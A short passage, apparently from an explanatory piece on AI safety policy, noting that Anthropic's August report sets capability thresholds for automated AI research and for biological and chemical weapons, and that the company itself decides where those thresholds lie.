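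Capability thresholds also depend on judgement. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company currently decides where to set it and when to change it.
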